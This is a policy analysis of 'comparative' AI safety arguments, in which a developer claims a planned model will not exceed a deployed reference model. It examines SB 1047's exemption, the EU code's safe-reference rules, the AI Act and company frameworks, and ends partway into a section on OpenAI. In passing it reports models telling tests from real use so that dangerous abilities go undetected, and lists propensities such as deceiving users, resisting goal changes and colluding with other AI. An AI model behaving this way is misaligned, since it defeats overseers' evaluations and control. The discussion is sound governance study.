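# Arguing that a planned AI model will not exceed systems already deployed

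## What the argument claims and what it assumes

In AI safety and regulation, a comparative argument is the claim that a planned AI model brings no new risk because it will not exceed a model already deployed and studied. The developer making this claim, whether to a regulator, a licensing body or its own safety board, is called the applicant, and the deployed model is called the reference model. A 2024 California bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allowed for such comparisons, and AI companies use them in their own safety policies.

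The argument can save a great deal of work. A full assessment is the complete set of risk evaluations that a rule or a company framework requires for a new model. Repeating it looks wasteful if experts have already put one model through it and the next will be a smaller, related model. However, the applicant makes this argument before training, when nobody can examine the new model.

### What a reviewer has before training

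Safety arguments about AI usually rest on tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers might set out such arguments, sketches an "inability argument" that the risk is tolerable because the system lacks the skill to do serious harm, even if it tried. The developer breaks that claim down into red lines, each a dangerous ability the system must lack, and offers evidence that the system crosses none of them. The paper presents this only as an illustration and does not promise that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems. A developer can draw the same red lines for an untrained model but has no evidence to offer, because no one can test the model until training has produced its weights, the numbers that make it up.

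That leaves the applicant's plan and the record of other people's models, from which a reviewer can draw forecasts and comparisons.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system for advanced AI that uses forecasts. The applicant projects the model's capabilities at successive points in training, and the projection determines which safety and security measures must be in place before training starts. Those measures should include a buffer, so that they would still be adequate if the model turned out somewhat more capable than expected. The proposal relies on the applicant's self-interest to encourage honest forecasts, because too high a forecast means paying for needless precautions, while too low a forecast risks a halt in training or closer scrutiny. This is sensible, but the penalty for a low forecast applies only if someone later measures the model. An applicant whose comparative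 argument exempts it from full assessment avoids much of that measurement, so it has less reason to fear the consequences of forecasting too low.

The applicant has to predict only that the planned model will be no more capable than a known system, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of how capable it will be. The weaker claim is still a prediction about a model that nobody has trained yet, and whether it is a good one depends on how models get their abilities.

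### How a large model is made

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. A convenient measure for this stage is pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

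Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This stage teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not measure these effects. Post-training's share of the total is growing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a finished model use more computing power while it works out an answer.

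Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need to run continuously for about 1,600 years to reach 5 x 10^25 FLOP, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips. Compute matters to reviewers because it is one of the few quantities an applicant can state, at least roughly, before training begins.

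The last step is release. Developers use safeguards to limit the harm a capable model can do. They train it to refuse certain requests, monitor its use, restrict who gets access, and protect the weights from theft. If the weights are closed, the developer runs the model on computers it controls and sells access, so it can shut out a customer or withdraw the model altogether. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model, run it privately, and retrain it, even to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot take back the copies.

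Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. The deployed frontier counts only released models, since a developer may have a stronger one that it has not released. Both change over time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of AI safety cases, uses "frontier systems" to mean systems that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a model can be at the frontier when its developer plans it and well behind by the time it is finished.

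At the end of 2026, the best deployed models are highly capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before release these models solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices, and in 30 hours turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The evaluation group METR measures models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, based on a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found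 none of the results useful, although the newest models came much closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier.

Some of these abilities are dangerous. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The help had limits, since none of the reports so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Still, a promise to stay below the deployed frontier rules out little, because a model below that frontier can be very capable.

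### The four premises

Written out in full, the comparative argument runs as follows.

1. The reference model's risk is acceptable.
2. The planned model will not exceed the reference model in any dangerous capability or tendency.
3. The developer will release the planned model under conditions at least as strict as the reference model's.
4. One more model of that kind adds no material risk.

Therefore the planned model brings no new risk that calls for a full assessment.

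The conclusion depends on all four premises, but applicants tend to argue for premise 2 and leave the others unstated, perhaps because the technical work goes into premise 2. Suppose a company wants to train a model that finds flaws in software, and argues that the new model will be no better at this than one thousands of firms already use.

Suppose first that nobody has closely examined the model those firms use, and that criminals are already using it to break into hospital networks. Premise 1 is then false, and a new model that matched that model exactly would be just as harmful. A model's presence on the market is weak evidence that its risk is acceptable. Gangwar (2026) recounts in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Anthropic withdrew earlier models in its Fable and Mythos lines from the market because of government directives. A thorough assessment is better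 evidence, though not conclusive. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before deployment. If the assessors missed something in the reference model, everyone who later relies on the comparison will miss it too.

Suppose the old model is harmless enough and the new one has the same overall benchmark score, but the new one is worse at explaining flaws and better at turning them into working attacks. The overall score hides this difference, and premise 2 fails for the ability that matters. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of unevenness in leading systems, which excel at hard tasks and stumble on easier ones. An applicant cannot rely on pretraining loss instead. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Their pretraining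 loss was almost the same, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored lower than its o3, 137 against 149, despite having a lower loss.

The word "tendency" in premise 2 needs care, because a model can be less capable than its reference and still behave worse. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists capabilities and "propensities" separately. Its fourteen capabilities that may be sources of serious risk include offensive cyber skills, help with weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight. Its ten propensities are things a model is inclined to do, such as produce misinformation, perform unreliably, resist changes to its goals, and collude with other AI systems. Less compute gives some reason to expect weaker capabilities but no obvious reason to expect better propensities. A small model trained in a hurry might well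 deceive its users more often than a large one.

Premise 3 fails if the new model matches the old one in every ability and habit, but only the old one's developer watches for suspicious use and closes attackers' accounts. Anthropic's current models show why such differences matter. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, which Anthropic says allow it to offer the model to all users. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has authorised can use it. An applicant planning an equally capable model with loose safeguards and open access could cite Mythos for the safeguards and Fable for the access, but neither is a precedent for combining the two.

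This also ties premise 3 to premise 1. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies judged the models acceptable with those safeguards in place, so an applicant who relies on that judgment has to adopt the safeguards too.

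Finally, a new model can add risk even if the first three premises are true, that is, if the old model is acceptable and the new one is no more capable, no worse behaved and no more loosely released. For example, an attacker banned by the old model's developer can open an account with the new company and try again, even if both companies police their own customers equally well. The risk of accidents also grows with the number of models. If every model of some kind has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a serious accident, a regulator might accept that for one model. With ten such models, and accidents that are independent of one another, the yearly chance of at least one accident is about one in a hundred. Premise 4 denies that the next model adds risk in ways like these. It is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already there.

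"No more capable" and "adds little risk" are different claims that are easily confused. Once two models exist, testers can at least try to compare their capabilities. Judging how much risk a model adds requires comparing the world with it to the world without it, so the answer also depends on who can use the model, how many copies run, what tools it can use and how well its likely victims can defend themselves. The EU code lists such factors separately, including the number of users, the ease of removing a model's guardrails and the chance of theft.

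A model's capability relative to deployed systems does not determine how much risk it adds. An equally capable model may add a good deal of risk, for instance if it is free to download and its predecessor was not. A more capable model may add very little, if its extra skill is in chess or if only a few vetted laboratories can use it. The developer of such a model may have a good safety argument, but the argument would not be comparative and would need evidence about the new model itself.

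### Models R, A, B and C

Four invented models illustrate the argument's steps. R is the reference model, and A, B and C are planned models whose developers each want to rely on a comparison with R.

| Model | Developer | Status | Training compute | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | An established AI company | Released in December 2025 after full assessment | 5 x 10^25 FLOP | Closed weights |
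| A | R's developer | Planned for January 2027 | 1 x 10^25 FLOP | Smaller than R; closed weights |
| B | Another company | Planned for January 2027 | 5 x 10^25 FLOP | New data and more reinforcement learning than R; open weights |
| C | The developer of the most capable deployed model | Planned | 2 x 10^26 FLOP | Four times R's compute |

The sizes are realistic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU places its safety and security duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, a group that includes GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Model A would be exactly at that threshold. Kaplan states that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026) adds, in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. Model C would use at least twice as much compute as most of those Claude models.

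A is the clearest case because it uses a fifth of R's compute and its developer has inside knowledge of R. B uses the same amount of compute as R but differs in data, training method and release terms, and its developer has to argue from a model that another company built. C's developer has no stronger deployed model to point to, either its own or another company's.

R will also be thirteen months old when A and B are due. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of task the best models can manage has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that pace it grows roughly twelvefold in thirteen months. A developer starting work on A or B now can use methods that R's developer did not have.

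## What a Californian bill and the EU code demand of a comparison

How much a comparison with R helps the developers of A, B and C depends on the rule they have to satisfy. Both AI companies, in their own policies, and public authorities have set terms for such comparisons. California's legislature put a comparative test into a bill in 2024 and removed it before the bill reached the governor. The EU's code of practice has contained one since July 2025. The AI Act, the EU law behind the code, also uses a comparison to decide which models its heaviest duties cover.

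### California's limited duty exemption

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have placed safety duties on developers of "covered models", roughly those that take more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The duties were meant to prevent disasters arising from what the bill called hazardous capabilities. These included helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included a model doing that much damage on its own, through conduct that would be criminal if a human did it.

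A very large model might have none of these abilities, so the bill let its developer claim a limited duty exemption before training started. The California Legislature's version of June 5, 2024, the last to contain the exemption, allowed this if the planned model would score lower than a reference model on every relevant benchmark and have equal or lesser general capability. The reference model had to be either one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or one that already had an exemption.

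So the developer could only use a reference model that lacked hazardous capabilities even without its safeguards. The bill's definition of a hazardous capability included abilities that appear only after outside experts modify a model, and it listed removing safeguards as one possible modification. At 5 x 10^25 FLOP, R falls outside the bill's scope and could in principle serve as the reference. But if R's assessors had found that it could help a novice make a pathogen, and had accepted it because its refusals and monitoring keep that ability out of reach, R could not serve as the reference under the bill, however well those safeguards worked.

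This limited the exemption to models no more capable than the strongest one that anyone had shown to be harmless. While all frontier models were harmless, every developer except the leaders could have used the exemption, and one exempt model could have served as the reference for the next. Once frontier models acquire hazardous capabilities, even a developer far behind them can lack a model that qualifies as a reference.

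The benchmark condition was probably too strict to work as written. Scores are noisy, so a slightly weaker model will sometimes beat its reference on one test by luck. If the chance of that is 5% on each of 20 independent benchmarks, the weaker model has about a 64% chance of coming out ahead on at least one (1 − 0.95^20). The exemption also referred to the benchmarks in the bill's definition of a covered model, but the June version deleted the part that mentioned them. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have had to fill the gap with guidance, due by July 2026.

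An exemption would have saved a developer a lot of work. Without one, it had to:

- protect the model from theft, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers;
- be able to shut the model down promptly;
- write a safety protocol that specified its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- refrain from training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained;
- test the finished model, and put safeguards in place before releasing it;
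- have its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

An exempt developer still had to report some safety incidents to the state, such as a model behaving unsafely when no user had asked it to. It did not have to report the theft of the model's weights, presumably because a harmless model would still be harmless if stolen.

The developer determined for itself that a model was exempt, without needing official approval, and sent the Frontier Model Division a certificate stating the basis for that determination, again under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. But the bill required tests of the finished model only from developers without an exemption, so an exempt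 developer had no duty to run the tests that would have revealed its mistake.

The bill did have a partial remedy. An exemption was "unreasonable", and gave no protection, if the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards or testing body, had identified it by the time of release. The developer therefore had to keep up with what others were discovering about similar models until release. A reviewer working under any rule could usefully ask for the same.

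### Why California dropped it

Considering the exemption was originally mandatory. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill's March version, describes a "positive safety determination" that every developer of a covered model had to consider before training. The developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. If so, it certified this to the state; otherwise, the duties applied. Amendments of April 16 changed "shall" to "may" and introduced the name "limited duty exemption". They left the comparison with a harmless model unchanged, but a developer that did not want an exemption no longer had to consider whether it qualified.

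The June version relaxed the standard of proof. A developer had to give "reasonable assurance" that there was no hazardous capability, rather than exclude the possibility of one. Under the bill's text, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

The June text also changed the baseline for judging what was hazardous. Under the April text, an ability was hazardous if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model. The June text compared the new model with a world that lacked only non-exempt covered models, so help that exempt models already gave could not make a new model hazardous. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, welcomed the change in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* because comparing a model with having no covered model at all could have led to absurd results. The change makes the definition a test of marginal risk, with a baseline that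 can rise as exempt models improve.

Mowshowitz thought the exemption kept the bill from burdening harmless models. A developer whose model would be less capable than the best non-hazardous models only had to point this out. Mowshowitz also expected that anyone training on $100 million of compute in 2026 would be behind somebody with a bigger model, and so could have claimed the exemption. But the exemption would have applied only if the bigger model was non-hazardous, and the models that companies released in 2025 with extra safeguards against biological misuse would have been doubtful references at best.

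In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection decided to abolish the exemption. It gave its reasons in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18. According to the analysis, asking developers to assess a model that does not exist yet is confusing. The analysis also quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that a developer has to train a model to test it but could not train it until it had made the determination, a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent the training of frontier models altogether.

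The Chamber was wrong about the second half. A developer without an exemption could still train a model if it carried out the ordinary duties, and could claim the exemption afterwards if tests of the finished model found nothing hazardous. The Chamber was right that nobody can test an untrained model, but the exemption before training rested on a comparison with a model that already existed. That comparison is manageable for a developer planning something much weaker than a model already shown to be harmless, but it becomes hard when the two models are close in capability.

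The committee also gave its own argument, which is less convincing than it sounds. It reasoned that the bill treated models above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky, so exempting some of them entirely made little sense.

The same analysis concedes that models trained with 10^26 FLOP may be harmless, and that testing them rigorously may make no sense in five years, when models up to a thousand times larger exist. The exemption would have covered that case without a change to the compute threshold. The committee instead proposed letting the Frontier Model Division revise the threshold from 2027.

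Removing the exemption simplified the bill and closed a potential loophole. But it also meant that a developer far behind the strongest harmless model would have had to do the same risk assessments as the leaders. The bill contained no comparative test when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his objections was that a law aimed at the largest models could miss smaller, specialised ones that are just as dangerous. An applicant who relies on a planned model's smaller size faces the same objection.

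### Safe reference models in the EU code

The EU's comparative test is still available. It appears in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). That chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code has 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

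A signatory to the EU code may treat a planned model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk. A model might therefore qualify for the risk of cyberattacks but not for manipulation. When the developer releases the model, it has to justify in its Model Report both that the reference model is safe and that the new model is similarly safe or safer. The Model Report is the safety document that goes to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI.

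Appendix 2.1 of the code sets the conditions for the reference model. The model must either have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and had a Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The developer must have enough visibility into its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable.

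R came out in December 2025, so it needs the full assessment, which it has had. Older models are exempt. The exemption is a convenient way to start a new system of rules, but it allows comparisons with models that nobody assessed to the code's standard. For those models, premise 1 of the comparative argument rests on the absence of known problems, and a reviewer should ask how hard anyone has looked for them.

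Only A's developer meets the visibility condition for R. It owns R, and the code presumes that a developer can see enough of its own models. B's developer cannot inspect R, because R's weights are closed. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article, notes that the necessary information is typically available only for models from the same provider. B's developer could instead compare B with an open-weight model from before July 2025, which it can download and study. But the best models have improved so much since then that B would probably exceed it.

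### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2.2 covers the planned model. Suppose that A's developer wants to use R as its reference for the risk of cyberattacks.

The comparison starts with risk scenarios, which are accounts of how a model could lead to harm. The developer must not foresee any scenario for A that differs materially from those for R. A smaller, weaker model can fail this condition because it is cheaper to run. If R's price kept attackers from running ten thousand copies at once, and A will cost a tenth as much, then A has a scenario that R lacked.

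A must also score no higher than R on relevant, up-to-date light-weight benchmarks, which are quick tests rather than long expert studies. Equal scores are acceptable, within a negligible margin of error. The Californian bill was stricter and required a lower score every time. But light-weight tests may miss the ability that matters, such as carrying out a long, multi-step attack.

Finally, the models must have no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk. The comparison covers architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and "affordances", which are the tools and access that a model has. The EU code differs most from the Californian exemption on this requirement. Under the code, R can be dangerous without its safeguards and still be a safe reference model, as long as A's safeguards are no worse. B would fail this requirement even if its developer could see everything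 about R, because users can remove the safeguards from open weights.

The word "known" is a weakness, since a developer that investigates less will know of fewer differences. The code partly makes up for this by requiring the developer to analyse the new model's risks in any case. A reviewer can also ask what the developer did to look for differences. A's developer will have to account for thirteen months of new training methods.

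### A benchmark result that does not exist yet

Before A is trained, its developer can only forecast its benchmark scores. Nothing in Appendix 2 lets a forecast count as a result, so A's status as "similarly safe or safer" is at best provisional until A has been trained and tested.

This matters for the safety margin, the distance below the reference model that an applicant must show to allow for error in the comparison. Under the code, the margin must be wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information, but no number is set. Suppose that R scores 75 on a test of hacking skill, and that forecasts for models like A have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five points. If the developer predicts a score of 70 for A, there is about a one-in-six chance that A will score higher than R. If the developer predicts 65, the chance falls to about one in forty. A margin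 that is adequate once A has been tested may therefore be far too small while A is still being planned.

The code offers a way to check a forecast during training. It requires signatories to run lighter evaluations at set trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development (Samwald et al.). A licensing body could accept A's forecast as grounds for starting training, then ask for benchmark results after, say, 25% and 50% of the planned compute has been used. It would need another check after post-training, because that stage can add a good deal of capability.

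The reviewer can also check A's application against R's Model Report, which has to describe how the developer intends to develop the model further over the next six months and how the developer's future models may differ from its current ones. If R's latest report described plans for a big change in training methods and A's application describes A as more of the same, the reviewer can ask about the discrepancy.

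The comparison can also fail after release. Suppose that in March 2027 criminals use R in a serious attack, and R stops qualifying as a safe reference model. Under the code, A's developer then has six months to find another reference model or bring A under the full set of duties, and A can stay on the market in the meantime. The Californian bill would have been harsher on a developer that discovered an error in its own comparison, requiring it to stop operating the model at once. Six months is a long time at the current pace of AI, but another part of the code should prompt earlier action. It requires developers to update a Model Report within a reasonable time if a serious incident, including one involving a similar model, materially undermines the case for the model's safety.

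### What the status saves

"Similarly safe or safer" status mostly relieves a developer of outside scrutiny. Signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators before release, but a model with this status is exempt for the risk in question. The status also lifts the usual duty to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards and any record of its reasoning.

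If the model has the status for every systemic risk the developer identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the code requires for a developer's most capable models, and need not publish a summary of the Model Report. If all the developer's models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its safety framework either.

Unlike the Californian exemption, Appendix 2 does not let a developer avoid a full assessment. The developer still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents, though it may reuse earlier assessments where they still apply.

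This division of labour can be defended because qualified outside evaluators are scarce, and it makes sense to send them to models that might be dangerous in new ways. But the developer judges its own comparison, and a favourable judgement excludes the people best placed to find a mistake in it. For A, a reasonable compromise would be to have outsiders repeat the benchmark comparison with R, which takes far fewer resources than a complete evaluation.

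The code contains one more, much simpler comparison. Samwald and colleagues exempt a model from the entire commitment on cybersecurity if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because nobody gains much by stealing something weaker than what is free. The open model does not have to be a safe reference model, and the commitment does not specify which capabilities count or how to measure them. If B's developer publishes a strong model, every developer of a weaker one can stop protecting its weights under this part of the code. Stopping would be a mistake if the model is weaker in general but better at one dangerous task.

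### The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models

These provisions matter only to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", so an applicant in the EU should begin with the AI Act. A model belongs in that category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the code, a developer instead compares its model with one that has been found safe.

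The definition does not name a date, and the natural reading is that it refers to the most advanced models at any given time. On that reading, a model could leave the category because others had overtaken it, even though its ability to help with a cyberattack had not changed. The Commission can still place a model in the category by its own decision, using wider criteria that include the number of users.

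Since comparing capabilities is difficult, Article 51 adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer shows otherwise. The Commission can change this threshold, but it does not adjust automatically as methods improve. B and C are well above the threshold. A is exactly at it, so the presumption does not apply, but a small overrun in training would trigger it.

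Article 52 sets out how a developer can contest the classification. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. With the notification, it may submit substantiated arguments that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, when these arguments have to rest on forecasts. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the category and the duties apply.

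The word "exceptionally" suggests that being a little behind the leaders will not be enough. However, the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so an applicant that can show a large gap between its model and the most advanced ones has a serious argument. A's developer might have one if A slightly exceeds the threshold, particularly if A's predicted scores are far below those of the best models of January 2027. B's developer would struggle to make this argument because B uses five times the threshold's compute and will have newer data and more reinforcement learning than R.

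The table sets out the three tests. The Californian column follows the version of June 5, 2024.

| | California's limited duty exemption | EU code, Appendix 2 | AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Removed from the bill in June 2024; governor vetoed the bill | Voluntary code, published July 2025 | Binding law |
| Comparison with | A model that manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities, or an exempt model | A safe reference model, chosen for each systemic risk | The most advanced general-purpose models |
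| What the developer must show | Lower scores on all relevant benchmarks; equal or lesser general capability | No materially different risk scenario; no higher benchmark scores; no known difference that raises risk; a safety margin | That the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk |
| Role of safeguards | Do not count | Count, if at least as good as the reference model's | The Act's definition concerns capabilities |
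| Timing | Before training | Forecast before training; benchmark results by release | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| Who decides | The developer, under penalty of perjury | The developer, with a justification to the AI Office | The European Commission |
| What success saves | Nearly all the bill's duties | External evaluation, outside access, some updates and publication | All duties specific to models with systemic risk |
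| If the comparison fails later | Report the error and stop operating the model | Six months to find a new reference or meet the full duties | The Commission can classify the model by decision |

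## How AI companies use comparison in their own frameworks

An AI company that updates its models every few weeks cannot run every test on every version, so it needs a rule for deciding when a new model differs enough from the last to require a full assessment. Companies set out such rules in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and how they will respond to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Magic.

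The first frameworks, in 2023, were voluntary. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the companies still write their own rules. A company that uses a comparison under its own framework therefore also decides whether that comparison is good enough.

### Meta's reference class

Meta makes its comparison earlier than the others. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is now in version 2, which came out after December 2025, when METR still listed the framework under its old name.

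When Meta plans a model, it outlines the expected capabilities, the expected compute needs, the intended uses and the type of release, from internal use to open weights. It compares this outline with its own and other companies' models to identify a "reference class" of comparable models. The class helps Meta anticipate the new model's risks, choose assessments and judge whether existing safeguards would suit the model. Meta also tests the models in the class and publishes those results alongside the new model's.

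During development, Meta compares the model's performance with what it expected from the reference class. It also watches for abilities that would matter in particular attacks. Either check can lead to further tests. For example, Meta would typically run cybersecurity tests on a model that reaches a certain level of coding ability.

This use of comparison is sensible because it guides the testing and does not replace it. If the forecast was too low, the routine tests should show that, as long as they cover the ability in question. Meta can also include other companies' closed models in the class. B's developer could use R in this way, although R would not qualify as a safe reference model under the EU code.

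A model still needs assessment even when there is a reference class to compare it with. Meta publishes a "preparedness report" on a new frontier model it has pretrained from scratch, however closely the model resembles an older one. If Meta were developing A and B, each would need its own report.

Meta treats updates to a released model more leniently. An update needs a new report if it involves a substantial increase in compute, crosses one of Meta's risk thresholds, or materially increases relevant capabilities, for instance by adding new tools. Meta measures the increase in compute from the last version that had a report. This is a good baseline because five updates that each add 5% of a model's original compute would all look minor compared with the version before, but together they add 25%. However, Meta does not define "substantial", so an outsider cannot tell whether a 25% increase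 would require a new report.

At Meta, smaller changes keep the risk rating of the underlying model, and safeguards must remain at least as strong. This applies even to changes that increase dangerous capabilities, provided they are "non-material". It is reasonable to presume that the rating still holds after a small change to a model Meta has already tested, but the presumption would be much weaker for a newly trained model that only resembled an old one. Meta also updates the report if it moves a model from closed to open release.

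### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

From October 2024 until early 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so better methods counted the same way as a larger training run. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records this rule. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, was the last before Anthropic replaced the rule.

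Suppose R's developer had adopted this rule and R was the last model it had assessed. A uses a fifth of R's compute, so its methods would have to be twenty times as efficient as R's for A to reach the fourfold mark. But A is due thirteen months after R, and more than six months of post-training improvements would probably have accumulated by then. A would therefore meet the time condition, though not the compute condition. A model with C's compute would reach the fourfold mark without any improvement in methods.

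Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six because the shorter interval pushed its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. When it announced the change, the company acknowledged that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late in 2024. At the doubling rate that METR measured, the length of task the best models can manage now roughly triples in six months.

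The original policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer" to leave room for growth between the model Anthropic had tested and a dangerous one. Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

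Anthropic had full access to its own models but could not say with confidence what a sixfold increase would do to them. B's developer knows much less about R, so a reviewer should be sceptical if the developer claims to know precisely how far B will fall below R.

### What replaced the trigger

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the fourfold trigger. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

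Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. A new release does not need its own Risk Report. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a new model only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. That earlier analysis can be in a Risk Report or a system card, the testing and safety document that companies often publish with a model.

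Anthropic's rule for internal models compares risks, whereas its rule for public releases compares capabilities. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, either from automated research or from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A public model that was no more capable than its predecessor but more likely to deceive would not trigger a separate analysis, although Anthropic would have to cover it in its next Risk Report.

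The internal rule is now the more important of the two. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up.

The policy also lets Anthropic analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Under a rule like this, R's developer could probably cover A in its next regular report, since A should be weaker than R, which it has already analysed. B's developer could not rely on R this way, because it has not analysed R's risks itself.

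"Significantly more capable" has no numerical definition, and the policy's loss of fixed commitments has drawn criticism. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises on which many people had based important decisions, and described its basic design principle as flexibility. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has become dangerous, and that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid.

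Both points have some merit. Estimating effective compute also takes judgment, so the old trigger was less objective than it looked. But an outsider could ask for the estimate and dispute it, and would find it harder to dispute a company's view that its new model is more capable but not significantly so.

If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers at the company, must all approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as one of the policy's additional oversight commitments. A licensing body could similarly have more senior people decide the applications that rely most on comparison.

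### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic

OpenAI combines a forecast with a comparison. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers a new or updated deployment if it has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability and no existing safeguards report addresses the resulting risks. The framework can therefore exclude a weak model, or a strong one whose risks OpenAI has already addressed. It covers minor updates and small models derived from larger ones if their capabilities rise unexpectedly.

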